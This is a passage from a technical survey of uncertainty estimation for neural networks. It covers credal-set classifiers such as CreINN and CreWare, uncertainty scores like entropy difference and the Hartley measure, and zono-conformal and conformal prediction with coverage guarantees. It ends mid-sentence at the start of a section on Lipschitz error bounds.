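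## Probability intervals and credal sets for classification

Training can fit a pixel's interval to the pixel's true value, but a labelled photograph doesn't come with true class probabilities. Its label gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. According to *CreINNs*, intervals trained to contain these values could shrink to single points. The paper proposes the credal-set interval neural network (CreINN), a classifier with interval weights that returns a lower and an upper probability for each class. It learns these bounds indirectly, through a single prediction computed from them.

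### From interval weights to probability intervals

A CreINN uses the same interval arithmetic in its hidden layers as the reconstruction network in the previous section. It stores each weight as a midpoint and a nonnegative radius, so the lower limit never exceeds the upper one during training. The last layer gives an interval $[\underline a_k, \overline a_k]$ for each logit, and the network then turns these intervals into probabilities.

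Applying the softmax to all the lower limits and then to all the upper limits doesn't work. In the paper's example, three logits lie in $[0, 1]$, $[-1, 0]$ and $[1, 3]$. The lower limits give the first class a probability of 0.24 and the upper limits give it 0.11, because the third logit rises faster than the first. The interval softmax moves one logit at a time instead, and holds the others at their midpoints $m_j$:

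$$\underline q_k = \frac{e^{\underline a_k}}{e^{\underline a_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}, \qquad \overline q_k = \frac{e^{\overline a_k}}{e^{\overline a_k} + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{m_j}}.$$

The example then gives $[0.11, 0.25]$, $[0.04, 0.10]$ and $[0.55, 0.90]$.

*CreINNs* states that any ordinary network with weights inside the intervals has probabilities inside these limits. But the proof also holds the other logits at their midpoints, and a real network's logits can be elsewhere in their ranges. For example, logits of 1, −1 and 1 are all within their ranges but give the first class a probability of 0.47, well above the supposed maximum of 0.25. A CreINN's intervals are therefore learned scores rather than proven output bounds. Sound limits would put the competing logits at the opposite ends of their ranges, which gives $[0.05, 0.47]$, $[0.02, 0.21]$ and $[0.42, 0.94]$.

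Deep networks also need batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer using their mean and spread over a small batch of images. The interval version normalises midpoints and radii separately, which keeps the intervals from growing out of control in a 50-layer network. A normalised radius can be negative, so the method takes its absolute value. This can make an unusually narrow interval look the same as an unusually wide one. For example, if the radii in a batch average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, radii of 0.3 and 0.7 become −2 and 2, and both intervals come out equally wide unless the learned scale and shift correct for this.

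### The set of distributions within the limits

Probability intervals define a credal set, which contains every distribution that respects all the limits and sums to one:

$$Q = \Bigl\{ q \;\Big|\; \underline q_k \le q_k \le \overline q_k \text{ for every } k, \;\; \sum_k q_k = 1 \Bigr\}.$$

Because of the sum, some limits may be out of reach. Suppose three classes have the intervals $[0.30, 0.70]$, $[0.20, 0.45]$ and $[0.05, 0.20]$. The second and third classes can take at most $0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65$ between them, so the first must have at least 0.35. In general, the reachable limits are

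$$\underline q_k^* = \max\Bigl(\underline q_k,\; 1 - \sum_{j \ne k} \overline q_j\Bigr), \qquad \overline q_k^* = \min\Bigl(\overline q_k,\; 1 - \sum_{j \ne k} \underline q_j\Bigr).$$

The other five limits in the example don't change. The first class now has the interval $[0.35, 0.70]$, and its lower limit is still below the second class's upper limit of 0.45. The set doesn't determine which class is the most probable, because it contains both $(0.35, 0.45, 0.20)$, where the second class is, and $(0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$, where the first is.

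To choose a class, a CreINN moves the same fraction $\alpha$ of the way up every interval, choosing $\alpha$ so that the resulting probabilities sum to one. The lower limits in the example sum to 0.60 and the widths to 0.75, so $\alpha = 0.40/0.75 = 0.53$. This gives $(0.54, 0.33, 0.13)$, and the network picks the first class.

Training applies the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, to this single distribution. No term in the loss rewards wide intervals on images the network misclassifies. The widths affect the loss only through $\alpha$ and the limits, so experiments are needed to determine whether they carry information about errors.

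### Scores read from a credal set

A flag needs one number per prediction. The most common scores use the Shannon entropy,

$$S(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. The upper entropy is the highest value in the set and serves as a measure of total uncertainty. The lower entropy is the lowest value, and measures the noise in the outcome that remains under even the most decided distribution. Their difference serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

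In the example, the most even distribution in the set, $(0.40, 0.40, 0.20)$, has an entropy of 1.52 bits. The lowest entropy in the set is 1.08 bits, at $(0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$, a difference of 0.45 bits.

The generalised Hartley measure is based on the probability that the limits assign to a group of classes without dividing it among them. The first two classes must have at least 0.80 together, because the third has at most 0.20. Their own lower limits add up to only 0.55, so the remaining 0.25 is assigned to the pair as a whole. The measure multiplies each such amount by the base-2 logarithm of the group's size and adds up the results.

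| Score | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Upper entropy | 1.52 |
| Lower entropy | 1.08 |
| Entropy difference | 0.45 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.37 |
| Largest gap between a group's upper and lower probability | 0.35 |
| Mean width of the intervals | 0.25 |
| One minus the largest lower probability | 0.65 |

The largest gap is the maximum mean imprecision (MMI), introduced in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025). The last score in the table, a measure of total uncertainty, comes from *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026). If the set contains only one distribution, this score equals one minus the softmax confidence, so it extends the usual baseline to sets.

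### How well CreINNs find errors and unfamiliar images

*CreINNs* trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 in its main experiment and used SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. The baselines included two variational (approximate) Bayesian networks, a deep ensemble of ten ordinary networks, and the Laplace bridge, which approximates a distribution over the softmax outputs of an already trained network. Each model was trained 15 times.

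The measure for errors is AUARC, the accuracy among accepted predictions averaged over all rejection rates. It is roughly one minus AURC, so higher is better. The AUARC figures use total uncertainty, or ordinary entropy for the plain network. For the models without credal sets, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUARC | OOD AUROC, epistemic | OOD AUROC, total |
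|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 81.4% | 0.950 | – | – |
| CreINN | 84.2% | 0.943 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Variational network, Flipout | 74.4% | 0.897 | 0.702 | 0.738 |
| Variational network, local reparameterisation | 73.1% | 0.887 | 0.703 | 0.734 |
| Laplace bridge | 85.7% | 0.966 | 0.745 | 0.761 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.2% | 0.966 | 0.783 | 0.796 |
| Five CreINNs | 87.3% | 0.970 | 0.791 | 0.895 |

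A single CreINN was more accurate than the plain network but had a lower AUARC, so it must have ranked its errors less well. The rescaled AURC from the section on scoring, where 0 is the best possible order and 1 is random, adjusts for the difference in accuracy. It is about 0.19 for the plain network and 0.30 for the CreINN. The ensemble of CreINNs has the highest AUARC in the table, but this is due to its accuracy. Its rescaled value is about 0.18, slightly worse than the deep ensemble's 0.16.

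The OOD results are better, though a single CreINN leads the variational networks by about 0.025 at most, no more than the variation between training runs. Five CreINNs with averaged limits reached 0.895 using upper entropy, a tenth above the deep ensemble. Their entropy difference did little better than the deep ensemble's epistemic score, so nearly all of that advantage came from total uncertainty.

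A second experiment tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays. With only two classes, a single interval describes the credal set, and its width is the epistemic score. Rejecting images by width gave the CreINN ensemble an AUARC of 0.938, compared with 0.960 for total uncertainty and about 0.88 for random rejection. A deep ensemble reached 0.948 with its own epistemic score and 0.954 with total uncertainty. Both epistemic scores were informative, but they were weaker warnings than total uncertainty.

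A CreINN took 4.6 times as long per image as a plain network. Interval arithmetic should only double the time, but the code was not optimised. The variational networks took 120 to 133 times as long with ten samples per image. The Laplace bridge took only 1.4 times as long and did better than a single CreINN on every measure in the table.

CreINNs can also take intervals as inputs, for instance to represent an image whose noise or brightness lies within a known range. Their uncertainty scores rose as the noise or brightness increased.

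### Credal sets without interval weights

Most later credal predictors compute their probability limits using ordinary weights. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) sets the limits for each class to the lowest and highest probabilities that any ensemble member gives it. This turns an existing ensemble into a credal predictor without retraining, although computing the uncertainty scores takes extra time.

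Other methods train the ensemble members differently to make their disagreement more useful. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains each member with a different degree of emphasis on the training images with the largest losses. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) accepts models that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. In credal deep ensembles, each member predicts intervals, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that these ensembles detect OOD inputs better than standard ensembles.

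*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) computes probability intervals from one trained network instead of an ensemble. It shifts the network's logits as far as possible while the network still fits the training data almost as well as before. The range of the shifted logits gives the intervals.

Sultana, Wang and colleagues (2025) still used interval weights in *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification*, deriving them from a Bayesian network's weight distributions. Accuracy on MNIST rose from 72% to 91%. The improvement mostly reflects a weak starting point, since 91% is below the 95.8% that the tiny network reached in Liu and colleagues' test of the robustness radius.

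### Limits that depend on nearby training examples

Ensemble members that learned from the same data may agree on an input unlike any of it. Löhr and colleagues therefore base the width on the training examples themselves. Their method, CreWare, from October 2026, compares an input's internal features with those of its 200 nearest training examples and gives each a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. Let $e_k$ be the total weight of the examples from class $k$ and $e$ the sum over all classes. The central estimate is $\hat p_k = e_k/e$, and the limits for class $k$ are the two values of $p$ that solve

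$$\left(\frac{p}{\hat p_k}\right)^{e_k} \left(\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p_k}\right)^{e - e_k} = 0.95.$$

If all the nearby examples belong to one class, that class's lower limit is $0.95^{1/e}$, where $e$ is the total weight of the examples, and its upper limit is 1. The interval is $[0.995, 1]$ for a total weight of 10, $[0.60, 1]$ for 0.1, and $[0.006, 1]$ for 0.01. The central estimate is 1 in all three cases, but the last interval excludes almost no possible probabilities for the class.

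The table gives AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from four OOD datasets, using the entropy difference as the score. Each ensemble has ten members. Places365 contains photographs of scenes.

| Credal predictor | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mixtures of the members' predictions | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| Bayesian networks with different priors | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
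| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Distributionally robust ensemble | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Decalibration, one network | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| CreWare, one network | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

CreWare leads on every dataset, by 0.008 to 0.021. The distributionally robust ensemble performs about as well as the much simpler credal wrapper, although *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports consistently better results than earlier credal classifiers. The comparison doesn't include CreINNs. It also has no detector that uses feature distance alone, so it can't show how much of CreWare's lead comes from the credal set and how much from looking up similar examples.

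The differences were far larger when the familiar data were microscope images of blood cells. With breast scans as the unfamiliar data, the credal wrapper's AUROC was 0.025 because its entropy difference was almost always smaller on the scans than on the blood cells. CreWare's AUROC was 0.983. The other ensemble methods also did much worse than guessing on breast and retina scans. Like softmax confidence, a score based on agreement can rank inputs far from the training data as the safest.

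CreWare's sets also grew as corruption made blood-cell images harder to classify, while the other methods' sets barely changed even though accuracy fell. CreWare trained in about a tenth of the time the ensembles took. It must store features for the training images (45,000 for CIFAR-10), but replacing those features with 1,000 cluster centres hardly affected OOD detection.

### Acting on the set instead of flagging it

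Löhr and colleagues developed CreWare for choosing actions when rare outcomes cause very large losses. They judge a decision rule by its average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. For each action, their rule uses the distribution in the credal set that makes large losses most harmful, then picks the action that does best under that assumption.

In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or about 27% for the whole route. If the data contain one safe crossing of a cell and no crashes, the upper limit on its crash probability is 0.85. After eight safe crossings, it is 0.21. An equally cautious agent that used only the observed crash rate treated the cells as safe until the data included a crash. The agent that used credal sets always took the longer route and never crashed. The upper limit isn't guaranteed to hold,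 because twenty safe crossings lower it to 0.09, just below the true probability of 0.10.

### Problems with the entropy difference

Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, criticised the usual ways of reducing a credal set to a number, and the entropy difference has since drawn the most criticism. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) finds that upper entropy and the Hartley measure are well justified, but that scores defined as a difference violate most desirable properties.

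The difference between the maximum and minimum entropy depends on where the set lies as well as on its size. With two classes, if the probability of the first lies in $[0, 0.2]$, the entropy ranges from 0 to 0.72, so the difference is 0.72. If the probability lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$, the entropy ranges only from 0.97 to 1, so the difference is 0.03. Both intervals have the same width, but the first scores about 25 times as high because entropy changes quickly near certainty and hardly at all near an even split. A useful warning for errors should score the second interval higher, because only the second leaves the predicted class open.

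The difference can also stay the same when the set grows, though it never falls. The intervals $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0, 1]$ both contain 0 (a certain outcome) and 0.5 (an even split), so both have the maximum score of 1. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* counts this as a violation of monotonicity, because it holds that a strictly larger set should get a higher score.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Computing the Hartley measure involves every group of classes, which means 1,023 groups for ten classes and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Upper entropy generally has no simple formula. *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) proposes an algorithm that bounds it from below and above, so users can stop once the error is small enough. The scores of González-García and colleagues need only simple arithmetic on the ensemble members' probabilities. Their epistemic score is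 exactly half the MMI for the same set, so the two rank predictions identically.

### Whether another score changes the ranking

Löhr and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 comparison using the mean interval width instead of the entropy difference as the OOD score. CreWare still scored highest on every dataset. The single-network decalibration method improved from 0.911 to 0.942 on SVHN, where it already beat the Bayesian networks, and now also beat them on the other three datasets in the table. The ensemble methods did slightly worse, with the credal wrapper falling from 0.971 to 0.955 on SVHN, so the entropy difference was the better score for them despite its theoretical faults.

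Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, computing several epistemic scores from the same predictions, which came from six kinds of Bayesian network and ensemble. Three scores used the credal set. Others treated the individual predictions as equally likely. These included mutual information (the epistemic score of the deep ensemble above) and a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from the single distribution that fits them best. The tissue images in the table come from hospitals that were not in the training data.

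| Score | CIFAR-10, AUARC | Tissue images, AUARC | CIFAR-10 and SVHN, AUROC | Ordinary and corrupted ship images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.830 | 0.856 |
| MMI | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.846 |
| Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.766 | 0.825 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.817 | 0.851 |

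The entropy difference was the worst score for finding errors on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, its AUARC corresponds to an AURC of about 0.024, a third higher than the Hartley measure's 0.018, although the AUARC values are close. The Hartley measure was best at OOD detection. The Wasserstein distance, which needs no credal set, matched it on errors and came close on OOD inputs, so the choice of score mattered more than the choice between a credal set and a list of predictions.

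On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two studies reached different conclusions about the entropy difference. Löhr and colleagues found it better than mean width for ensembles, while Wang and colleagues found it worse than the Hartley measure and MMI. The studies used different networks and compared the entropy difference with different measures, and AUROC was much higher in the first study. Results for one score and one kind of network may not carry over to others.

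The Hartley measure might also catch errors that softmax confidence misses. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) plotted entropy and the Hartley measure against confidence for six models on CIFAR-10, including a CreINN. Entropy followed confidence closely, while the Hartley measure was almost unrelated to it. This difference can help catch errors only if the Hartley measure is related to them.

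For finding errors, it may be better not to isolate epistemic uncertainty. González-García and colleagues compared scores on 59 datasets with at most ten classes, using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve as a percentage. Among the epistemic scores, the entropy difference averaged 79.5, the Hartley measure 87.1 and their own score 86.8. Scores that do not isolate epistemic uncertainty did better, with averages of 88.4 for upper entropy, 88.6 for one minus the largest lower probability, and 89.2 for lower entropy. Noisy outcomes can make a prediction wrong even when the probability intervals are narrow, and a score that measures only the size of the credal set does not reflect that noise.

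## Prediction zonotopes with a coverage guarantee

A credal set has no guarantee about how often it contains the right answer. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee by using a model's errors on labelled cases to build a set of plausible answers for each new case. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model and needs only some labelled cases that were not used in training.

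Suppose a model predicts a number and there are 19 such cases. Sort their errors $|y - \hat y|$ from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true value 90% of the time, take the error with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18.$$

If the 18th smallest error is 4.2, the interval for every new case is the prediction ±4.2. This works if the new case is exchangeable with the 19 old ones, which means that every order of the 20 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability at least 18/20. The model doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor model gets a wide interval.

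A common error score for a classifier is one minus the probability it assigns to the true class. If the chosen quantile of these scores is 0.8, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. For three classes with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set would contain the first two.

### Uncertainty inside the network

A constant interval like ±4.2 can't show which predictions are unreliable, and separate intervals for several outputs don't capture how their errors vary together. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a predictor that returns a zonotope whose size and shape depend on the input.

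They start with a trained network $f(x)$ and insert extra variables $u$, which leave the prediction unchanged when they are all zero. Some of these variables shift the outputs directly and others shift the biases of hidden neurons. Let $D(x)$ contain the rates at which the outputs change with each variable at $u = 0$. In the version used for the experiments, the prediction set is

$$\mathcal{Y}(x) = \{\, f(x) + D(x)\,u \;\mid\; |u_j| \le \alpha_j \text{ for every } j \,\}.$$

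This is a zonotope centred on the original prediction. Its directions are the columns of $D(x)$, each multiplied by a scale factor $\alpha_j$. Because the formula is a linear approximation, the set misses some outputs the altered network could produce and includes some it couldn't. That doesn't affect coverage, which comes from fitting the scale factors to labelled cases.

Take the one-neuron network $f(x) = 2\tanh(x)$, with one variable inside the neuron and one on the output, giving $2\tanh(x + u_1) + u_2$. The half-width of the set is

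$$2\bigl(1 - \tanh^2 x\bigr)\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2,$$

which equals $2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ at $x = 0$ and about $0.14\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ at $x = 2$. Suppose the network misses the true value by 0.5 at $x = 0$ and by 0.1 at $x = 2$. The smallest factors that cover both cases are $\alpha_1 = 0.215$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.070$. The half-width is then 0.5 at 0, 0.25 at 1 and 0.1 at 2, whereas a constant interval would need 0.5 everywhere.

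At $x = 10$, far from both cases, the half-width is only 0.07 because the neuron is saturated and shifting its bias has almost no effect. Lützow and colleagues also used tanh neurons in their experiments. In a tanh network, the first layer saturates along almost any direction away from the data, so the set eventually stops changing. Its size therefore does not reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

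### Fitting the scale factors

The scale factors come from a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. It minimises the total size of the sets over a sample of inputs, on the condition that each labelled case $(x_m, y_m)$ has some $\beta_m$ with

$$|\beta_m| \le \alpha, \qquad y_m - f(x_m) = D(x_m)\,\beta_m.$$

Permitted values of the variables must account for every error. The volume of a zonotope is not a convex function of the scale factors, so the program measures size by the widths of the set along the coordinate axes. It adds the same measure for ten randomly rotated copies, which penalizes sets that are long in a diagonal direction. In the best case, adding the rotated copies reduced the volume to about two thirds of what it was without them. The interval-weight method for medical images also fits its intervals to known errors,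 but it uses gradient descent, which may not find the best solution.

Too many variables make the program slow and weaken the guarantee, so Lützow and colleagues use all the output variables and a random tenth of the hidden biases. This choice gave smaller sets than a more elaborate method that looked for variables with different effects. With at most 300 labelled cases, fitting took less than a second on all four regression tasks they timed.

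For a classifier, the zonotope for each labelled case only has to contain a point where the true class has the highest score. The prediction for a new input is the set of all classes that have the highest score somewhere in its zonotope. This set contains more than one class exactly when the predicted class's lead over some other class falls to zero or below somewhere in the zonotope. Kopetzki and Günnemann used essentially the same test, except that the size of their region came from a chosen perturbation, while here it comes from mistakes on labelled cases.

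### The guarantee

Let $\eta$ be the coverage of the fitted predictor on new cases. It depends on which labelled cases happened to be available. If there were $n$ of them, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the program fitted $d$ scale factors after removing $r$ cases as outliers, then

$$P(\eta \ge 1-\epsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - \binom{r+d-1}{r} \sum_{i=0}^{r+d-1} \binom{n}{i}\,\epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{n-i},$$

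and on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta] \;\ge\; 1 - \binom{r+d-1}{r}\,\frac{r+d}{n+1}.$$

New cases must come from the same distribution. The proof also assumes that the program has a unique, non-degenerate solution and that the inputs used to measure set size are independent of the labelled cases.

When no cases are removed, the average bound holds because at most $d$ cases determine the $d$ scale factors. A new case can fall outside its set only if it would have been one of these cases had it been included in the fitting, and the chance of that is at most $d/(n+1)$. Split conformal prediction fits one number, so $d = 1$. With 19 cases and one error above the cut-off, the formula gives $1 - 2/20$, the 90% from the earlier example.

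The extra flexibility therefore weakens the guarantee. The table shows the coverage each method guarantees with 90% confidence. The standard method fits one interval per output and may remove the stated number of cases for each output.

| Task | Cases removed | Standard conformal | Zono-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings, 77 labelled cases | 0 | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| | 5 | 73.8% | 50.7% |
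| Five tasks with two outputs, 1,000 cases each | 0 | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| | 5 | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| RF1, eight outputs | 0 | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| | 5 | 89.1% | 93.8% |

The order reverses in the last row because the standard method can remove five cases for each of eight outputs, or 40 in total.

### Finding outliers

A single odd case can make every set larger, but the best case to remove is not always the one with the largest error. In the one-neuron example, suppose the errors are 0.5 at $x = 0$ and 0.4 at $x = 2$, so the half-widths at these inputs add up to 0.9. Removing the case with the larger error reduces this total to 0.8, while removing the other reduces it to 0.54. Shifting the neuron's bias hardly affects the output at $x = 2$, so covering an error there requires a wide set everywhere.

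Lützow and colleagues therefore look for boundary points, the cases that would fall outside their sets if some scale factor shrank slightly. A second linear program finds them all at once. An exhaustive search tries every sequence of removals among them, while a greedy search keeps only the best removal at each step. The greedy search was much faster and gave nearly the same result, so they used it in the main experiments. Removing the cases with the largest prediction errors was faster still but noticeably worse. If set size is to serve as a warning, removing outliers may discard examples of the rare failures that the warning should catch.

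### Set sizes in the experiments

Lützow and colleagues ran experiments on ten regression and four classification tasks, with 30 networks for each. They used 75% of the data to train the networks, 10% to fit the sets and 15% to test them. They compared their sets with intervals from standard conformal prediction and from interval predictor models, which have uncertain coefficients whose ranges are fitted so that the output intervals contain the data. They built the interval predictor models within their own framework, so the comparison with those models mainly tests the shape of the sets.

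Zonotopes were generally smaller at similar coverage. They helped most when output errors were strongly related, as in predicting a solar installation's output for each of the next four hours. They helped little on a dataset of blog posts, because the fitted zonotopes were almost boxes. On MNIST and a dataset of forest types, the zonotopes left substantially fewer possible classes, with slightly lower coverage.

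The standard regression intervals had the same width for every input. Lützow and colleagues left out more advanced conformal methods, which also adapt to the input, because those need additional data or access to the training data. The results therefore don't show that zonotopes are better than every adaptive alternative.

### When a large set is a warning

Lützow and colleagues measured coverage and set size, but not whether predictions with larger sets had larger errors. For classification, the guarantee still limits how many wrong predictions get no warning, if a set with more than one class counts as a warning. The set always contains the predicted class, because the original prediction is the zonotope's centre. If the prediction is wrong and the set contains only one class, the set must miss the true class. The share of inputs with a wrong prediction and no warning therefore can't exceed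 the share whose sets miss the true class.

On MNIST, the method fitted 36 scale factors to 1,000 labelled images, so with no removals the average coverage is at least 96.4%. On average, at most 3.6% of inputs can therefore get a wrong prediction that is not flagged. If the network were wrong on 10% of inputs, the flag would catch at least 64% of its mistakes, but at an error rate of only 3%, the guarantee would allow every mistake to go unflagged.

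The coverage guarantee doesn't limit false alarms or the error rate among unflagged predictions. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives two ways to reach 90% coverage with two classes. In the first, a method returns only the correct class for 80% of images, both classes for 10% and only the wrong class for 10%. If images given both classes are flagged, about one in nine unflagged predictions is wrong. In the second, a method returns both classes for 90% of images and only the wrong class for the rest, so every unflagged prediction is wrong.

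In Mehrtens and colleagues' experiments on skin images, single-class sets contained the true class more often than the overall target required. They attribute this to the network's confidence rather than to conformal prediction. Across all inputs, the sets met the coverage target, but coverage was above the target for moles, a common class, and below it for melanoma. For selecting accurate predictions, they recommend methods that guarantee accuracy among the accepted answers, as Gogulapati's thresholds do.

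With two classes, the usual score and a quantile above 0.5, the set contains both classes exactly when softmax confidence is at or below the quantile, so flagging such sets is equivalent to thresholding confidence. With $K$ classes, the number of classes in the set gives at most $K$ levels of doubt. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) considers a continuous alternative, the coverage level at which a set grows from one class to two. For two classes and the usual score, this also ranks inputs by softmax confidence. When there are many classes, Rabanser describes a rule that defers to a person whenever the set exceeds a chosen size.

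Some theory supports treating set size as a measure of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) proves that the reduction in set size when a model receives more information lies between two generalised measures of information, apart from errors in the model and its calibration. This supports using set size to compare sources of information, but it doesn't show that a large set on a particular input indicates a mistake.

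### Outside the calibrated range

Exchangeability can fail even when the process that produces the data has not changed. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted how long jet engines would keep running. When measurements from the same engines appeared in both the training and calibration data, the calibration errors were too small, and coverage on new engines was 1 to 6 percentage points lower than when each engine's data was kept in a single set.

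Conformal intervals can fail completely outside the range of the calibration data. *OmniPilot* (Balamurugan and Bush, 2026) predicts how many tokens per second a language model will produce on different hardware, with intervals meant to cover 80% of results. Within the range of the 460 benchmark runs, the average error was about 6% and coverage was close to the target. In five cases outside that range, none of the intervals contained the measured speed, and the errors were between 24% and 46%. The table shows the three cases with reported intervals.

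| New condition | Predicted speed | Interval | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar model family | 17,026 | 14,560 to 20,327 | 11,633 |
| Context of 16,000 tokens | 16,583 | 8,669 to 17,815 | 24,167 |
| Context of 32,000 tokens | 16,538 | 6,545 to 17,873 | 24,353 |

Interval width would have been a poor warning for the unfamiliar model. Its interval width was 34% of the predicted speed, compared with 44% for ordinary predictions that the system labelled high-confidence. A separate check, which tests whether each setting lies within the measured range, flagged all five cases. This was almost certain because Balamurugan and Bush had chosen cases outside the range. Five cases are also too few to show how often such a check would succeed elsewhere.

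The larger benchmark by Lawal and colleagues shows that the problem is common. They tested twelve methods on seven engineering datasets, using both data like the training data and harder cases such as higher temperatures, faster ships or a new kind of engine fault. Conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of ordinary test cases on every dataset, close to the 95% target. On the harder cases, the eleven methods that always gave an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%.

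Interval widths can help rank predictions by error even when coverage is low. A deep ensemble covered only 60% of the hard cases, but its median rank correlation between width and error was 0.65. Split conformal prediction covered 48% with intervals of constant width, so its correlation was about zero. An operator deciding which predictions to check would be better off with the ensemble, even though its intervals were far too narrow.

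The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input, and abstains by returning an infinite interval if too few of them do. It abstained on an average of 85% of the hard cases. Infinite intervals are useful warnings, but the method can still miss the true value when it does answer. On a dataset about concrete, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of the hard cases, and 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

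Medical data show the same weakness. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney-disease classifiers with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 80–98% on data like the calibration data, but 21–25% on another hospital's patients. Mehrtens and colleagues found that a change in how common each class was could break the guarantee even if the images looked the same. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images restored coverage for tissue images from new hospitals.

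*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) presents methods meant to make prediction sets larger on unreliable inputs. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the methods did this while keeping overall coverage at 90%.

### Reachable sets from samples

Conformal prediction can also enclose a network's own outputs instead of the true answer. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies it to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. The method runs the network on randomly altered versions of an image, compresses the outputs to fewer dimensions and forms the convex hull of up to 4,000 of them. It then measures how far 8,000 further outputs fall outside the hull and expands the hull by the second-largest distance, scaled separately for each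 output value.

With confidence

$$1 - R^n - nR^{n-1}(1-R),$$

at least a fraction $R$ of new random alterations give outputs inside the expanded set. For $n = 8{,}000$ and $R = 0.999$, the confidence is 99.7%. Using the largest miss instead would give the simpler formula $1 - R^n$ from Marzari and colleagues. Each alteration gets a single score for the whole image, so the guarantee covers all pixels at once.

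This use needs no labels, and exchangeability holds because the user generates all the samples. But the guarantee applies only to changes drawn in the same way, not to those an attacker might choose. On street scenes, the method left fewer than 0.1% of pixels undecided, while two other methods left 5% to 39%. Those methods give a stronger guarantee about the changes, covering every change up to a given size, but for an averaged version of the network.

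The undecided pixels could serve as a warning map, though a pixel with a stable class can still be misclassified. Producing the map took an average of 5.6 to 18.3 minutes on three datasets. A simpler version that uses only a box took an average of 3.5 minutes on the street scenes.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm guided by a camera. For each of 200 starting positions, they made one random camera shift of up to one degree and one millimetre and recorded the largest resulting change in the robot's commands. They took the second-largest of the 200 values as a radius meant to hold for 99% of new starting positions. It held for 99 or 100 of 100 new starting positions. Training that shrinks zonotopes passed through the control network reduced the median radius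 from 0.191 to 0.111.

The radius bounds how far the camera shift can move the robot's commands, whether or not the original commands were right. In a wider test on ten tasks, the robot trained to have small zonotopes had a radius of 0.084 when placing two coffee pots on a stove, but succeeded in only 14% of attempts with the normal camera. When putting a bowl in a drawer, it had a radius of 0.293 and succeeded in 94%. Each radius also applies to every start of a task, so it doesn't show which attempts will fail.

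## Bounds from labelled examples and a Lipschitz limit

A different kind of bound uses labelled examples and a limit on how fast the correct answer can change to find a range that contains that answer, without using the network. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) explain in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* that it applies to an unknown function that can be observed only through samples.

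The limit on change is a Lipschitz limit. A function $f$ obeys the limit $L$ if

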